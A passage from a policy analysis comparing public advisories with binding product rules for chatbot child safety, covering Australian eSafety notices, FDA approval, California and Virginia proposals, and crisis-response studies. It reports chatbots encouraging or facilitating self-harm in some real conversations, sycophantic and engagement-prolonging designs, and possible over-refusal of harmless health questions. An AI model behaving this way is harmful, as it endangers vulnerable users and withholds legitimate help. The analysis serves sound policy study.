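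Australia advised parents about chatbots in February 2025 and imposed binding rules on companies in March 2026. In October 2025, eSafety sent legal notices requiring the companies behind four companion services, Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, to explain how they protected children from sexually explicit conversations, self-harm and other dangers. The notices did not require the companies to change anything, but failing to answer could cost them up to A$825,000 a day.

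eSafety published a report on their answers in March 2026. None of the four had robust age checks. They relied on app-store ratings or on users stating their own age. Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to crisis support when they detected signs of self-harm in a chat, and Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation.

The Age-Restricted Material Codes had recently come into force for chatbots. The industry drafted these codes, but they are legally enforceable. A companion chatbot must use appropriate age checks if it generates sexually explicit material, and it must provide crisis and mental health information. A company that breaches a direction to comply can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

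| Service | What it did after the notice |
|---|---|
| Character.AI | Introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026 and removed chat for under-18s |
| Chub AI | Withdrew from Australia by blocking users there |
| Chai | Ended free access to chat and required a subscription |
| Nomi | Promised further age checks |

These changes vary in how much they protect children, and Character.AI's is the most substantial. Chai's subscription may keep out children who can't pay, but it isn't an age check. Nomi had only made a promise. Chub AI's withdrawal also removed the service for Australian adults, and a determined teenager could get around the block with software that hides their location.

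The advisory's own effect is impossible to isolate. eSafety reports only what the companies did after the notices, when they also knew that binding codes were coming. Character.AI was also under pressure in the United States, where attorneys general wrote to it in August 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered it in September to provide information about the safety of its chatbots, and California passed SB 243 in October. JCOTS dates Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors to 2025 and does not describe it as specific to Australia, so the Australian notice was probably one cause among several.

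Chub AI blocked Australia specifically, so the pressure on it almost certainly came from Australian regulators. The company may have been responding to the notice, the codes or both. The advisory is a less likely cause because it contained no requests or requirements for companies. It may have helped by building public support for the later steps, but eSafety could have sent the notices without it.

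eSafety's notices fall between an advisory and a product-level mandate. They forced four companies to disclose facts that parents could not have found out, such as how many moderators they employed. eSafety could then use the answers to decide where enforcement was most urgent.

### Approval before sale

Approval before sale is the strictest form of regulation, because a company must show that its product is safe and effective before anyone uses it. In the United States, the FDA can require this of a chatbot sold to treat a mental illness. In November 2025 the FDA told its advisory committee that it had authorised more than 1,200 AI medical devices, but none that used generative AI for mental health conditions. A year later it still had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care, according to GAO.

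That doesn't mean the FDA has tested the popular chatbots and found them unsafe. Two companies have advertised that the FDA granted their mental health chatbots a designation that speeds up review. The designation doesn't guarantee authorisation. Some companies report completed or ongoing randomised trials, but the experts GAO cites want more high-quality studies and think it is too early to substitute any chatbot for professional care.

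The approval system also leaves out most of the chatbots that people confide in. Whether a product is a medical device depends largely on its intended use, so a company can usually avoid review by presenting its chatbot as a general assistant or a wellness tool. Martin (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argues that the FDA should treat ChatGPT Health as an unregulated medical device because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms. If the FDA agreed, companies could respond by seeking approval or by making their chatbots refuse more health questions, including harmless ones.

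Adam's Law relies on the FDA's judgement too. A chatbot may try to diagnose or treat a child only if its maker designed it for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device. This exception probably doesn't cover any mental health product yet.

GAO also doubts some of the protections that companies have added to general-purpose chatbots after reports of users harming themselves. Experts warned that some of these protections may not work, and that their development may not keep up with the technology. This is a problem for laws that require a protocol but don't require evidence that it works.

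### Evidence on whether the changes work

The laws are too new to have produced much evidence about harm. The Australian report is the nearest thing to an audit, but it relies on what companies told eSafety and mostly describes their practices before the codes applied. Under Adam's Law, companies that already offer a chatbot have until January 2029 to complete their first independent audit. They only have to publish a high-level summary, though California's attorney general can ask for the full report.

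Companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt from these audits until 2032. The exemption saves small firms a large expense, but in Australia the services with no safety staff were small companion services, and an audit might have helped them most.

SB 243 requires operators to begin reporting in July 2027 how often they refer users to crisis services. The figures won't show how many people called those services, and an increase in referrals could mean that more users were in crisis, that the company had become better at recognising them, or that it was referring people who didn't need it.

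JCOTS describes a 2025 study in which researchers simulated teenagers in crisis on 25 popular chatbots. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots. They also referred the user to a specific service in 73.3% of cases, compared with 11.1% for companion chatbots. The gap shows that safer replies are technically possible. Repeating the test after California's new duties begin would show whether companion chatbots had caught up.

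In the best-known comparison of a chatbot before and after a change, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated version of GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. No law had required the update. OpenAI set the standards and scored the replies itself, and the test did not measure what happened to real users.

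Scripted tests may also miss failures that appear only in long conversations. JCOTS cites a study of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had seriously harmed them. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm only 56.4% of the time, and in almost 10% of cases they encouraged or facilitated it. These failures occurred in real conversations that lasted much longer than most tests. The figures don't show how often chatbots fail in general, because people who report serious harm are not typical users.

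Other research that JCOTS cites suggests that safeguards can stop working as a conversation goes on. California's one-hour limit might therefore help even if it doesn't reduce a child's total use, as long as the next session starts afresh. Nobody has measured this possible benefit.

### Where users go instead

A rule can reduce harm on one service but increase it on another if users move there. The Australian report gives no figures on where Character.AI's younger users or Chub AI's Australian users went. In a 2025 US survey, 9% of teenagers had used Character.AI and 59% had used ChatGPT, so many of those who lost access to Character.AI probably already used a general-purpose chatbot.

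If the crisis test results held in ordinary use, a teenager in crisis who switched from a typical companion chatbot to a general-purpose one would get an appropriate reply nearly four times as often. A teenager who switched to a smaller companion service with no moderators could be worse off. One who stopped using chatbots could end up better or worse off, depending on who else they could talk to.

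Researchers could study this by surveying the same users before and after they lose access to a service. They would need to ask about every chatbot people used, not just the regulated one, because a fall in Character.AI's traffic would look like success in all three cases.

Changing a chatbot can also upset people who are attached to it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored the model for paying customers within days. JCOTS lists grief and anxiety after a product update among the harms of emotional dependence. A regulator that orders a sudden change may therefore hurt the users it wants to protect, at least temporarily. Companies could reduce this risk by giving notice and making the change gradually.

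### Design features instead of content

JCOTS recommends that Virginia regulate chatbots' design features rather than the subjects they may discuss. A ban on conversations about suicide, for example, could stop a chatbot from helping someone who wants to talk about a friend's death. A design rule would cover features that can do harm whatever the subject, such as flattery, messages that make it hard to leave, and follow-up questions that prolong a conversation.

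JCOTS proposes that every chatbot, by default, limit sycophancy, exclude romantic and sexual conversation, and use little language that makes it seem human. Adults could create an account and turn on more intimate features. Users could leave a conversation without obstruction and see how much time they had spent. The proposal covers all chatbots because JCOTS found that general-purpose ones can cause the same kinds of emotional harm as those sold as companions.

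Users who don't change the settings would get the safer version, and adults could still turn on the intimate features. But the adults who do are likely to include the loneliest, so the default may protect the loneliest users least.

Much of JCOTS's own list still consists of messages, including a permanent notice that the chatbot isn't human and a reminder every two hours to take a break. JCOTS would also exempt chatbots that limit continuous use to three hours or less, although the length of a conversation may matter much less than what the chatbot writes in it.

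JCOTS admits that little research shows particular chatbot features cause harm across the population, and that some of these features also help people. Follow-up questions, for example, can keep someone in a conversation for hours or help them explain what they need. JCOTS argues for acting anyway because companies hold most of the relevant data, so waiting for conclusive evidence could take as long as it has with social media. It wants companies to report harmful incidents and the legislature to review the results after a year, which would let Virginia correct mistaken rules.

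### Costs and enforcement

Some of the highest costs come from age checks. Adam's Law lets a company skip these checks if it gives every user the protections meant for children. But an adult whose age the company didn't know would then have the two-hour daily limit and couldn't change it. A company could also bar children, which would free it from most of the law's other duties. That might be the cheapest choice for a small firm, but children would lose whatever benefits its chatbot offered.

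How much privacy users lose depends on how their age is checked. California's system will let a phone or computer send an app the user's age bracket, one of four, so the app doesn't need a birth certificate or an image of the user's face. People who use a chatbot in a web browser may have to undergo facial analysis or show identification. Eichen and Leong report that a user's own statement of their age would not be enough under the state's proposed rules. Someone who wants to discuss their sexuality or an abusive partner might reasonably give up when asked for a face scan or identification.

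Age checks also make mistakes, and most of the people they misjudge may be adults even when the error rate is the same for adults and children. If a service has 900,000 adult users and 100,000 children, a check that misjudges 5% of each group would treat 45,000 adults as children and let 5,000 children in as adults.

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that legislators are copying approaches that have failed on social media, including age verification, content restrictions and bans. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms, and warns that companies will find it hard to follow different state laws. These are fair objections to a blanket ban. But parental controls depend on parents having the time and knowledge to use them, and some parents told JCOTS's interviewees or researchers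 that existing controls did not work well for them.

Enforcement may be the weakest part of these rules. Adam's Law allows penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, so a negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost a company up to $50 million. Families can also sue for actual harm, although emotional harm must amount to serious distress. But JCOTS expects state attorneys general to struggle with enforcement because they have few resources and many other consumer problems. Most states also lack a technical agency that could define vague terms such as "reasonable efforts".

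### Advisories and mandates side by side

| | Public advisory | Product-level mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | An authority can publish as soon as it is ready | Usually a year or more |
| Reach | Only people who hear of it, but it can cover any product | Every user of a service that complies |
| Cost | Cheap to publish; some people may give up useful support | Compliance, age checks and lost features |
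| Reversibility | Easy to revise, though people may remember the old advice | Needs a new law or code |
| Burden on the user | High: the user or a parent has to act | Low, apart from age checks |
| Evidence | Weak for chatbots, mixed for other hazards | Better for other hazards, but little from chatbot laws so far |

The difference in speed is smaller than it looks. Australia's codes took effect 13 months after its advisory, and companies began changing their products before then. California replaced much of SB 243 within a year of passing it, so a legislature can also correct a law fairly quickly if it chooses to.

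Reach favours mandates more clearly, except with fraudsters' chatbots and foreign services that ignore regulators.

How much a product rule takes away from users, compared with an advisory they can ignore, depends on the rule. Requiring a chatbot to stop encouraging self-harm removes nothing useful, but barring everyone under 18 from a service removes helpful conversations along with harmful ones.

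The evidence for mandates is strongest for laws that change the chatbot's replies and much weaker for laws that require reminders, though both bind the company equally. A legislature that adopts the KIDS Act's approach would accept the delay and enforcement costs of a mandate but get something close to an on-product warning.

Advisories can still be useful before a mandate takes effect. California's new default limits don't start until July 2027. Until then, a school or health department could tell parents how to set similar limits themselves and which chatbots offer parental controls.
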